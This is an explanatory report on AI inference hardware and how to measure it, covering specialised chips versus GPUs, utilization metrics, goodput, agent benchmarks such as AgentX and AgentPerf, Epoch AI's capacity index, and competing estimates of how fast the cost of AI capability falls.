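*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with GPUs and other accelerators. For Llama 3.1 8B and a small batch, Cerebras took 23% as long per token as an H100, and Groq took 30%, though the Groq figure is less direct because it came from an online service. Cerebras has over 6,000 times the H100's memory bandwidth but was only about four times as fast, because other delays dominate once reading from memory takes almost no time.

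The best platform depended on batch size, context length and model size. For Llama 3.1 70B with a context of 128,000 tokens, Cerebras offered the best combination of speed and energy use at small batch sizes. AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU and a chip from the start-up SambaNova became competitive at larger ones. Groq looked good until Golden and colleagues counted the communication between its many chips. The group calculated these results because it could not vary the batch size on all the machines.

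Some of the alternatives to GPUs draw a lot of power when idle. Idle GPUs drew about 20% of their rated power, compared with 30% for Intel's Gaudi, 40% for SambaNova and 80% for Cerebras. The "10–60% higher idle power" in the paper's abstract refers to these differences in percentage points of rated power. A Cerebras system has to be busy about 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. Specialized chips therefore suit a steady stream of urgent requests better than irregular demand.

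Software was another obstacle. Getting a Llama model to run on nine Groq racks took about a year and a half of coordination, and the racks could run only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. Several of the tested chips were old, including the first generation of Gaudi, so the rankings may not hold for current products, though they will probably still depend on the workload.

### Does hardware choose the models?

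If a new model design needs a chip that nobody sells, researchers may never find out how good it is. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the essential algorithms by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that neural networks require, and special-purpose chips were too expensive to keep improving. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers began running them on GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics.

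The Transformer fits this account well, since its training consists largely of big, regular matrix multiplications. Later changes fit it too. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls the path from ordinary to latent attention a "hardware-driven trajectory". In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek made each block of the network use mixing coefficients from the previous block because this halved the memory traffic of one operation.

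But none of this shows that a better design lost. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which is sympathetic to Hooker, concedes that the hardware lottery did not prove the alternatives superior. A fair test would give a rival design the same money and engineering, along with chips that suit it, and nobody has run such a test at full scale.

Some models have also succeeded despite fitting the hardware poorly. Transformers leave most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle during decode, and mixture-of-experts models produce irregular traffic that GPUs handle badly. Both became standard, and chipmakers responded with faster memory and bigger interconnect groups. Groq and Cerebras had hardware that suited small models very well, but developers kept making models larger. Hardware seems to strongly influence which designs researchers can try, and to have less influence on which useful designs stay in use.

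Diffusion language models could provide a clearer test of whether hardware alone determines which model designs succeed. They produce many tokens in one step and then refine them, so they use more arithmetic but don't have to read all the weights again for each token. Ma and Patterson list them as the only current trend that mainly needs more computation, which GPUs have in abundance. Yet DeepSeek's 2026 models still generate one token at a time, which suggests that hardware is not the only factor.

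## How can the useful capacity of AI hardware be measured?

A chip's data sheet lists its arithmetic speed, memory and links separately, and a chip that is strong in one may be weak in another. Anyone who wants to add up the world's AI hardware has to combine these into one number per chip. The usual choice is peak FLOP/s, which is easy to look up but can misstate a chip's useful capacity for AI agents by a factor of ten or more.

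### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is as much hardware as it takes to match the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. For N chips of the same kind:

H100-equivalents = N × the chip's peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit FLOP/s

Converting chips to H100 equivalents makes it easy to add up chips from different companies. Epoch AI's worldwide total passed 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The conversion is also better than counting chips because it accounts for their speed. In an example from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. The number of chips grew by about 65% in a quarter, but their combined arithmetic speed doubled because the newer chips were faster.

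A chip's measured capacity depends on the number format. A GB300 does about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it 2.5 H100-equivalents. With 4-bit numbers, it does 15 quadrillion operations per second. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so comparing the chips at their fastest formats makes the GB300 equal to 7.5 H100s. Nvidia often doubles such figures in its data sheets by assuming "sparsity", a mode that skips half the multiplications and that language models seldom use.

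The formula leaves out memory. It counts a B200 and a B300 as equal because they have the same peak 8-bit speed, but in the SemiAnalysis test with recorded coding sessions, eight B300s ran nearly twice as many sessions as eight B200s.

### How busy is the chip?

Chips rarely reach their peak speeds, so engineers also measure utilization. They use model FLOP utilization (MFU) for arithmetic and memory bandwidth utilization (MBU) for memory:

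MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

MBU = steps per second × bytes each step has to read ÷ peak memory bandwidth

Leaving out attention, a model uses about 2 operations per active weight to process each token in inference and 6 in training. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the hardware's peak operations per second that goes to these necessary operations, including attention if it is counted. Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

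MFU is most useful for training and prefill, where arithmetic is usually the limit. In decode it is nearly always low, even on a well-run system. Take again an ideal H100 with a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight and a 1 GB cache for each user:

| | 1 user | 8 users |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all users | 47 | 344 |
| MFU | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| MBU | 100% | 100% |

With eight users the chip produces seven times as much, but its MBU is the same. MBU can even fall when the service gets faster. For example, if software adds a fixed 5 milliseconds to each step and we ignore the cache, a single user gets 39 tokens per second at an MBU of 81%. Compressing the weights to 4 bits raises the speed to 65 tokens per second but lowers MBU to 68%, because the fixed delay now takes up a larger share of each step.

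A high MFU can also hide waste. If a server keeps discarding caches and rerunning prefill, its arithmetic units stay busy, and an operator who counts the repeated work as useful will report a high MFU. MFU also depends on which peak is used to calculate it. NVIDIA's figure of 1,648 trillion operations per second for a GB300 training DeepSeek-V3 is 33% of the chip's 8-bit peak but 11% of its 4-bit peak.

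Sometimes MFU and MBU are both low, and then neither identifies the bottleneck. Zhao and Liu blame memory capacity, which is why they proposed the capacity footprint in January 2026. They pair it with operational intensity, another name for arithmetic intensity. For a matrix of m × d weights, L tokens and a batch of B requests, the two are:

operational intensity = 2 × m × d × L ÷ (m × d + d × L + m × L)

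capacity footprint = m × d ÷ B + 2 × d × L

These formulas count numbers, which is the same as counting bytes if each number takes one byte. The three terms in the denominator are the weights, inputs and outputs. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, operational intensity is about 2 with one token and about 5,400 with 8,000 tokens. Counting only the weights would give 16,000 with 8,000 tokens, so the inputs and outputs can't be ignored in prefill.

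Each request's memory footprint is its share of the model's weights plus its own keys and values. Adding users shrinks only the share of the weights. For Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits and a context of 128,000 tokens, the footprint per request is 182 GB with one user and 55 GB with 11 users, the most that eight H100s can hold.

Bandwidth use can be low even when memory is full, because the chip may not read everything in memory at every step. Much of the memory may hold idle data, such as the caches of agents waiting for a tool or experts that no current token needs. This data leaves no room for more users, and the few active ones cannot keep the chip busy, so both measures can be low. An operator who sees two low percentages should therefore check how much of the memory is idle before buying faster chips.

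### Throughput at what speed?

Customers care about how many of them a machine can serve and how fast, which utilization does not measure. Larger batches raise throughput but slow the output each user receives, so a throughput figure means little without the corresponding output speed per user.

MLPerf Endpoints, a new test from MLCommons, reports both. NVIDIA (2026) gives the following results from the first round, in November 2026, for Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot. The Vera Rubin results are provisional until MLCommons verifies them.

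| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token, slowest 10% of requests | over 4.7 s | over 2.3 s |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per chip | 1,294 | 46 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

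Vera Rubin is 28 times better per chip but 11 times better per kilowatt, because the test allots each of its chips about two and a half times as much power. NVIDIA's headline figure, "over 10x", is per kilowatt. That figure is the relevant one for a company short of electricity, while the per-chip figure is the relevant one for a company short of chips.

Both ratios would change at another output speed. NVIDIA compared the racks at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user, and at that speed the GB300 rack handled only one request per chip, which suggests it was close to its limit. A system near its limit has hardly any time left in each step for more users. In an invented example with two systems, each user adds 0.1 milliseconds to a step on both, but the older system also has a fixed time of 18 milliseconds per step and the newer one has 6.

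| Required tokens per second for each user | Time allowed per step | Users on the older system | Users on the newer system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 ms | 320 | 440 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 20 ms | 20 | 140 | 7 |

Both rows are correct, and a seller of the newer system would naturally quote the second. In August 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported NVIDIA's own measurement that Vera Rubin delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agentic coding. "Up to" refers to the most favourable point on the curve of throughput against output speed. A buyer needs the whole curve, or at least the part that customers will accept.

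### Goodput

Goodput combines volume and speed in one number. It is the number of requests per second that finish within stated time limits. Suppose a provider promises the first token within 2 seconds and at least 30 tokens per second after that. As more requests arrive, a server might behave like this (the numbers are invented):

| Requests arriving per second | Requests finished per second | Share on time | Goodput |
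|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 98% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |

Throughput is highest in the last row, where four out of five customers wait too long. The server is most useful at about six requests per second. Some engineers instead define goodput as the highest load at which a set share of requests, such as 90%, is on time. By that definition, the server's goodput is between six and eight requests per second.

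Measuring goodput instead of total output can substantially change the size of a result. In the WEKA and Nebius test, adding flash storage raised output 3.7-fold and more than doubled the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds. If the requests were equally long in both cases, output from on-time requests rose about eightfold.

The drawback of goodput is that it depends on where the latency limits are set. If the limit for the first token is 2 seconds, a response that starts after 1.9 seconds counts in full and one that starts after 2.1 seconds doesn't count at all, though no customer would notice the difference. An operator can also raise goodput by abandoning requests that are already late. For agents, the request is the wrong unit. If 99% of calls are on time and a task takes 200 calls, only 13% of tasks will have no late call, but users notice the total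 time for the task, which a few slow calls may barely affect.

### The current tests

| Test | Organizer | Workload | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | MLCommons | Set lists of requests for several models | Throughput, in some modes within time limits |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 | MLCommons | Coding and business tasks with growing context | Throughput and output speed at several loads |
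| InferenceX, fixed length | SemiAnalysis | Single requests, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out | Throughput against output speed |
| InferenceX, AgentX | SemiAnalysis | Replayed coding-agent sessions | Throughput, output speed and time to first token |
| AgentPerf | Artificial Analysis | Replayed coding-agent sessions | Agents per megawatt within time limits |

MLPerf Inference is the oldest of these benchmarks. MLCommons chooses the models, requests and rules. Chip and server makers run the tests on their own machines and submit the results, which other participants can check. In "offline" mode, the system receives all the requests at once, so it can process them in large batches. In "server" mode, requests arrive at random times, and the result is the highest throughput at which 99% of them meet the time limits, a kind of goodput. In 2025, the limits for Llama 2 70B were 2 seconds for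 the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later one, or 0.45 seconds and 40 milliseconds in a stricter "interactive" mode.

MLPerf Inference v6.1 came out on 16 September 2026. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*, reports that it added tests of agents and of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before the model answers. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), the agent test is for edge systems, which run outside large data centres. The test is therefore probably not much help for comparing racks that serve thousands of agents.

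MLPerf Endpoints measures a model's speed by sending requests through an API, the interface that ordinary customers use. In its recorded sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the model's first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. An operator can make almost any model faster by reducing the quality of its output, so the software also compares the model's tool calls with reference values during the speed test. A separate run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, checks whether the model can still solve whole tasks.

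SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX itself, on over 1,000 chips that together draw about 2 megawatts. It repeats the tests continually as software changes. AgentX, which it added in August 2026, works as follows, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*:

1. Users of Claude Code who have agreed to take part send their requests through a program that records their length and timing and which parts repeat earlier text.
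2. SemiAnalysis removes the original text, and replaces it with artificial code of the same length that repeats in the same places.
3. From 393 such sessions, the test picks conversations and starts each one between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so that the caches are already full when measurement begins.
4. It replays them for an hour with a given number of simulated agents, including their sub-agents and the pauses while tools run, then does the same with other numbers.

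Because the text is artificial, the test cannot detect whether the model's answers have become worse, so it could miss a fault like the one in SGLang that scrambled part of the cache. Artificial text would also give misleading results for speculative decoding, since the draft model's proposed tokens might be accepted too often or too rarely. SemiAnalysis avoids this by fixing the number of accepted tokens at a value it measures separately.

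AgentX is also a closed-loop test, which means that each simulated agent waits for an answer before it sends the next request. If 100 agents each pause for 4 seconds between calls and each answer takes 10 seconds, the server gets about 7 requests per second. If answers take 20 seconds, it gets only about 4. Slow systems therefore receive less work, which is realistic for agents that are already running. Unlike AgentX, the server mode of MLPerf Inference tests what happens when new customers keep arriving at an overloaded server.

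AgentPerf comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and providers. It also replays recorded coding sessions, but it increases the number of agents until the system can no longer meet set targets for output speed and time to first token. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt of measured power, which is close to goodput but counts agents instead of requests. This is the easiest result for a buyer to use if the targets match what the buyer's customers want.

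### Who tunes the software?

A chipmaker that submits its own results can spend months tuning software for one test. SemiAnalysis complains in *About InferenceX* that entrants to other tests often submit software "purpose-built for the benchmark itself", so ordinary customers may not get the same speed. Such results are still evidence of what the hardware can do. A large AI laboratory has engineers who can do similar tuning, so its speeds may be closer to the submitted results than to those of a small company using standard software.

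SemiAnalysis tests publicly available software, but chipmakers tune for its test, AgentX, too. SemiAnalysis counts more than 50 improvements to open serving software that the companies working with it have contributed with AgentX as the target. Anyone can use these improvements, but they may suit AgentX's 393 sessions, which all come from one coding tool, better than they suit other kinds of agent.

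Even when a benchmark's organizer is independent, some of the published results may not be. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that NVIDIA published the first AgentPerf results for its own chips.

### The Inference Performance Index

Tests like these cover only the chips, models and settings that somebody has tried, so analysts need a common scale to estimate the total capacity of the world's chips. Epoch AI published one for inference, the Inference Performance Index, on 9 November 2026. In it, Li compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s.

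Turning specifications into capacity requires several choices. In its separate model from May 2026, the one fitted to 111 measured runs, Epoch AI chose a language model (Kimi K2.6), the number of input and output tokens per request, and a minimum output speed of 35 tokens per second for each user. It then calculated how many tokens per second one rack could produce and multiplied by the number of racks. The resulting capacity, measured in output tokens per second, depends on all of these choices.

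The AgentPerf results illustrate how far such a measure can depart from FLOP/s. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reported 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents with only 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed. The gain per megawatt was smaller, about 24-fold, because each GB300 uses more power.

Such a gap can arise because a model's weights take up a larger share of the memory in a smaller system. Suppose the weights take up 800 GB. Eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory, so the operator needs 16, which have 1,280 GB. After the weights are loaded, that leaves 30 GB per chip for agents' caches. A GB300 rack has 72 chips and about 20,700 GB of memory, and it needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves 277 GB per chip. Each GB300 chip therefore has about 9 times as much room for caches as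 an H100, although it has only 3.6 times the memory.

Bandwidth then matters in a similar way. If every step reads all the weights and all the caches at peak bandwidth, reading the weights alone takes 14.9 milliseconds on the 16 H100s and 1.4 milliseconds on the rack. The number of active agents per chip is:

| Tokens per second for each agent | 16 H100s | GB300 rack | Ratio | What limits the H100s |
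|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 69 | 9 | Memory capacity |
| 40 | 7.5 | 47 | 6 | Memory capacity |
| 60 | 1.5 | 31 | 21 | Memory bandwidth |

The table leaves out arithmetic and communication time, so the gain in every row comes from memory, bandwidth and the larger interconnect group. The gain is biggest where the older chips have almost no time left after reading the weights. The last row exaggerates the gap somewhat, because with so few agents on the H100s, many of the model's experts would go unread. For a small model with short inputs, all the advantages of the newer chips would shrink, and the ratio would be much closer to 2.5.

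### Capacity grew faster than compute

On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI combined the Index with its estimates of chip sales, counting all chips sold up to mid-2026. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. On average, a unit of 8-bit compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before.

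This is mainly because newer chips made up more of the total. In an invented example that gives the same growth rates, each old chip has one unit of compute and one of agent capacity, and each new chip has 2.5 units of compute and 9 of agent capacity.

| | Old chips | New chips | Compute | Agent capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 115 | 180 |
| After one year | 100 | 80 | 300 (2.6 times) | 820 (4.6 times) |
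| After two years | 100 | 272 | 780 (2.6 times) | 2,548 (3.1 times) |

In the second year compute grows just as fast, but agent capacity grows only 3.1-fold because most of the chip stock is already new. Epoch AI likewise expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. Vera Rubin could postpone the slowdown if its advantage over the GB300 is even roughly as large as NVIDIA reports, but each such gain requires another generation of chips with much better memory or links.

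In May, Epoch AI had projected that capacity and compute would grow at almost the same rate, 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long requests. That projection used only the growth of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so it left out gains from larger memories or larger interconnect groups. The later method seems better for agents. Still, the organization's two models, six months apart, produced quite different estimates of similar quantities, so it would be unwise to treat 4.6 as precise.

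The sales figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI has an official number for some of Amazon's chips, but it estimates Google's from Broadcom's earnings, press reports and the estimated production cost of each chip. If it overestimated sales of every chip by the same proportion, neither growth rate would change. If it overestimated sales of only the newest chips, both growth rates would be too high, and the error would be larger for agent capacity than for compute. Some chips that have been sold may also not be in use yet because they lack a building or a power supply.

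### What the numbers depend on

Any measure of hardware capacity for agents assumes a particular model. NVIDIA reports that on AgentX, the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's performance per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. An index based on one of these models could therefore be far off for the other. The most commercially important models are closed, so outsiders cannot check which of the two they resemble.

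The workload matters at least as much. In its May model, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million, a 40-fold difference, if each had 128,000. The chips would produce more than 500 million when running agents that reuse their caches.

Software can change the results within weeks. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a GB300 rack serving a single agent went from 596 to 848 tokens per second in about a month. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that tripled the peak throughput of B200 chips compared with vLLM, making them faster than all comparable published GB300 results. doubleAI sells the optimizer, and the GB300 would presumably also gain from it, so this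 doesn't show that the two chips are equal. But a well-tuned old chip can outperform a poorly tuned new one that is actually faster, so a ranking of chips should include the date and software version.

Chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are harder to measure. Counting HBM bandwidth gives Groq's chips zero, although they read their weights much faster than an H100 does. Counting on-chip bandwidth instead would hugely overstate how much faster Cerebras's processors are. For now, such chips are a small part of the world's supply, so leaving them out probably changes the totals little. If they became common, analysts would have to measure their output directly or model them separately.

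## How fast is progress once cost and speed are counted?

A model's score depends partly on how much computation the evaluator pays for, so progress can mean a higher score at any price or the same score for less money. Estimates of how fast the cost of a given ability is falling range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers holding different things fixed.

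### What extra tokens buy

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they write more before answering, and many providers let customers choose how much. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 lets customers set a token budget for reasoning, and Gemini 3 lets them choose a reasoning level. Providers generally bill this reasoning as output, even if customers never see it.

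Another way to spend tokens is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then with k attempts:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one right answer, but something has to pick it out. A test program can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Otherwise the system can take the most common answer, which helps only if the model is right often enough. If all the wrong answers agree, taking the most common of five answers raises a 60% chance of being right to 68% but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

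Longer reasoning costs the customer more money and makes them wait longer. Extra attempts also cost more money, but they can run in parallel, which adds little delay. A chart of score against cost therefore doesn't show how long the customer waited.

Two models can swap places as the budget grows. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models with more training compute score higher at any given number of inference tokens. In dollars the comparison can come out differently, because providers usually charge more per token for a large model. In this invented example, the large model's tokens cost ten times as much:

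| Tokens per task | Small model's score | Small model's cost | Large model's score | Large model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.1 cents | 45% | 1 cent |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 cent | 65% | 10 cents |
| 100,000 | 62% | 10 cents | 80% | $1 |

The large model scores higher in every row. But at 1 cent per task, the small model scores 50% and the large one 45%, while at 10 cents the large model leads, 65% to 62%. A leaderboard that lists only the best scores would show 62% for the small model and 80% for the large one, so a customer with one cent to spend per task would not learn that the small model scores higher at that price.

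List prices don't reliably show which model is cheaper to run, either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task, and in 21.8% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but its total cost was 22% higher, so it must have used roughly five and a half times as many tokens.

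### An index without a price

To calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases beyond that point. The capability scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

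The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does not adjust for cost, so a score obtained at a dollar per question counts as much as one obtained at a cent. A data table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* labels entries by effort setting, such as GPT-5 mini at medium effort. Aigazine, a small news site, reports in *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* that the index now uses each model's best result across all settings. If so, the index measures each model's best achievable performance.

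The choice of reasoning setting can matter a good deal. On ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark from ARC Prize, Epoch AI expects a model at 145 on its capability index to score 48% and a model at 150 to score 72%. If longer reasoning raised a model's score from 48% to 72%, the model would look five points more capable on that benchmark, which is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

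Epoch AI found that the top score on the index has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as it did before, according to IntuitionLabs. Some of that gain probably came from using more tokens per answer, but the index cannot show how much.

### Thirteenfold a year

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The data start in 2023, though Roodman and Bye say coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to 2021.

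Their best example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. (They call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.) The cost fell 725-fold, far faster than their average.

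How fast costs fall depends on the subject and on how recently a model first reached the performance level. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. Just after a model first reaches a level, the cost of that level falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Costs can also fall unevenly. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly moved for a long time and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

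Other estimates of this kind vary widely:

- Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* gives falls of 9- to 900-fold a year in the price per token, depending on the benchmark and the score.
- *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that the cost of a given score on two coding benchmarks halves about every two months, which is 64-fold a year.
- CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses measurements by Artificial Analysis, puts the fall over the past year at about 30-fold.
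- Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* puts it at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

### Less than twofold a year

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much lower figure, using a price index for January 2025 to July 2026 like those that statistical agencies use for computers. The simplest version of the index tracks each model's list price per token from month to month, and it fell only 7% a year. Providers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, and an index that only tracks existing models does not count the improvement.

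To include it, Zhu estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores and matched these estimates to 21,024 list prices. He then fitted this formula, with a separate fit for each 13-month window:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

Here β measures how much more providers charge for a more capable model, and the month effect is the change in price for a model of constant capability. The average log list price rose by 0.07 a year. But the models on sale also became more capable, which, given β, would by itself have raised the log price by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, a price drop of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

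The first version of the paper gave 0.73. That figure included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu used live web pages instead of archived ones, and the switch made prices appear to fall. The median price change was zero among models with prices in both July and August.

The table lists the main estimates in the same units. A fall of x in the natural logarithm of the price means the price drops by a factor of e^x.

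| What the estimate follows | Fall in log price per year | Factor per year | Percentage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye: cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 2.56 | 13 | 92% |
| Zhu: price per token of the same models | 0.07 | 1.07 | 7% |
| Zhu: price per token at equal capability | 0.51 | 1.7 | 40% |
| Zhu: cheapest token from a model above the January 2025 median | 0.46 | 1.6 | 37% |
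| Zhu: cheapest token from a model above the 75th percentile | 0.84 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Zhu: 56 models with usage data, 2025 only | 1.94 | 7.0 | 86% |
| Zhu: the same models, weighted by use | 3.07 | 22 | 95% |

### Where the gap comes from

Roodman and Bye look only at the cheapest option, while Zhu averages over everything on sale, but this difference can't fully explain the gap. When Zhu also followed only the cheapest sufficiently capable model, the price still fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

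Zhu's index counts tokens, whereas Roodman and Bye count questions answered. A newer model may need far fewer tokens for the same result. In Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get about 27% of the problems right in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A per-token index records the higher price but not the shorter answers. At the same output speed, the shorter answers would also cut a ten-minute reply to a little over one minute.

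The two estimates also cover different levels of ability. Roodman and Bye follow many levels that models had only recently reached, which is when costs fall fastest. Zhu's thresholds became easy to pass. The number of models above the median threshold rose from 14 in January 2025 to 268 in July 2026.

The estimates also depend on the period they cover. Roodman and Bye's data go back to 2023. In Zhu's data, the whole fall in the index came in 2025, and half of it came in two months, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

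The last two rows of the table suggest that the choice of models may matter most. For 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, Zhu found a sevenfold fall in 2025, or a 22-fold fall when he gave more weight to the models people used most. Epoch AI's figure of 13 lies between these two. Zhu's figures do not confirm it, because they cover a single year and he used a somewhat different method, but they make it hard to argue that 1.7 is the typical customer's experience.

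The price per completed task would best settle the question, and Zhu tried to calculate it. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His three estimates were a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, all with margins of error that include zero. He has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the first version of his paper. None of the margins includes a 13-fold fall, but his data cannot test that figure because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch AI's data.

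The 13-fold estimate is the more useful of the two for predicting how soon a new ability will become cheap. It assumes that customers will switch to whichever model and setting is cheapest, which is realistic for a firm that processes millions of documents but less so for one that has built its product around a particular model. Neither estimate adjusts for speed, so a provider that lowers its price by using larger batches counts as cheaper in both, even though its customers wait longer.

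### The same ranking on a different scale

Both estimates also depend on benchmark scores reflecting real ability. If the benchmark questions were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, its score will be too high. Contamination in a small, cheap model would make ability look cheaper than it is.

Zhu checked whether the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on his capability scale worked the same way for models from different years. Nine had enough data for the test, and six of those worked differently. Newer models may have trained on the questions, but other differences between the years could also explain the result. He then removed all six benchmarks and repeated his calculations.

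The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. The price index changed a lot:

| How Zhu treats errors in measured capability | Annual fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, fixed in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Standard statistical correction | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No correction | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The differences are 0.17, 0.40 and 0.51, and only the first could easily be due to chance. Zhu does not know which treatment is right.

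The price index depends on the distances between models, which can change even when their ranking stays the same. With all ten benchmarks and no correction, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7 times as much. Without six of those benchmarks, it cost 1.6 times as much. The same improvement in new models therefore counted for about half as much in the price index.

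Claims about the pace of AI progress have the same weakness, because they also depend on distances between scores. Zhu's capability scale correlates at 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which supports their rankings of models. The correlation is much weaker evidence that a five-point difference on the index means the same in 2026 as in 2024.

### Do users get the model that was tested?

A price cut is worth less if the customer gets a worse model. Zhu gives each model one capability value regardless of which company hosts it, so a company that serves a compressed version at a discount counts as offering the same quality at a lower price.

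With open models, researchers can compare a host's answers with those from the published weights. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models. They sent the same prompts to the hosted models and the original weights, then used a statistical test to check whether the answers could have come from the same model. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed detectably from those of Meta's original weights. A detectable difference isn't necessarily harmful, but customers had no way of knowing whether it was.

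In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared quality more directly by running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the same competition mathematics problems at many hosts. Several scored about 93%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80%. Microsoft traced the problem to its serving software, which ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used medium effort instead. Azure customers who requested high effort therefore got the same model at a lower point on its score-against-cost curve.

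Customers of closed models mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for longer contexts, affecting 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand.

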